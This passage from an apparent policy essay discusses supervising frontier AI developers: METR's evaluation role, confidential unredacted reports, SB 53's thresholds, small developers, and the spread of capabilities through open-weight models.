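Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for the state, can see nearly everything and is backed by an agency that can order changes, though he tells the public almost nothing. METR tells the public a good deal, but it can't order changes and depends on Anthropic for access. The government testers in the SAFE AI Act would have a legal right of access. Until then, developers could let evaluators give an unredacted report to CAISI or California's emergency office in confidence. The public would still see only the redacted version, but someone outside the company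 could check whether the redactions were fair.

### Small developers and open models

Supervising only large companies leaves out small developers. CCIA, a technology trade group, objects that small developers can build equally capable and risky models. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. SB 53's revenue test would exempt such a company from the heaviest duties, while a spending threshold would cover it once it spent fast enough.

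A spending threshold would still miss later imitators. Suppose that better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost

$1 billion ÷ 3^4 ≈ $12 million

after four years, and hundreds of companies could afford it. If one of them publishes the weights, anyone can run the model, and no supervisor can examine all the users. A lower threshold would only postpone this, and would bring in many start-ups that build nothing dangerous.

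Ball and Ramakrishnan worry little about developers splitting their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. They worry more about the spread of dangerous abilities, and admit they have no very good answer to it. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close cooperation between countries. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think supervision of the largest developers is necessary, because dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first.

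That would let the supervisor warn the government early about an ability, even if it can't stop the ability from spreading. If open models follow the best closed ones by several months, the government has about that long to prepare. This may be enough time to patch a software flaw that a model has found. It is less likely to be enough to prepare for a new pathogen, since even the first Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year.
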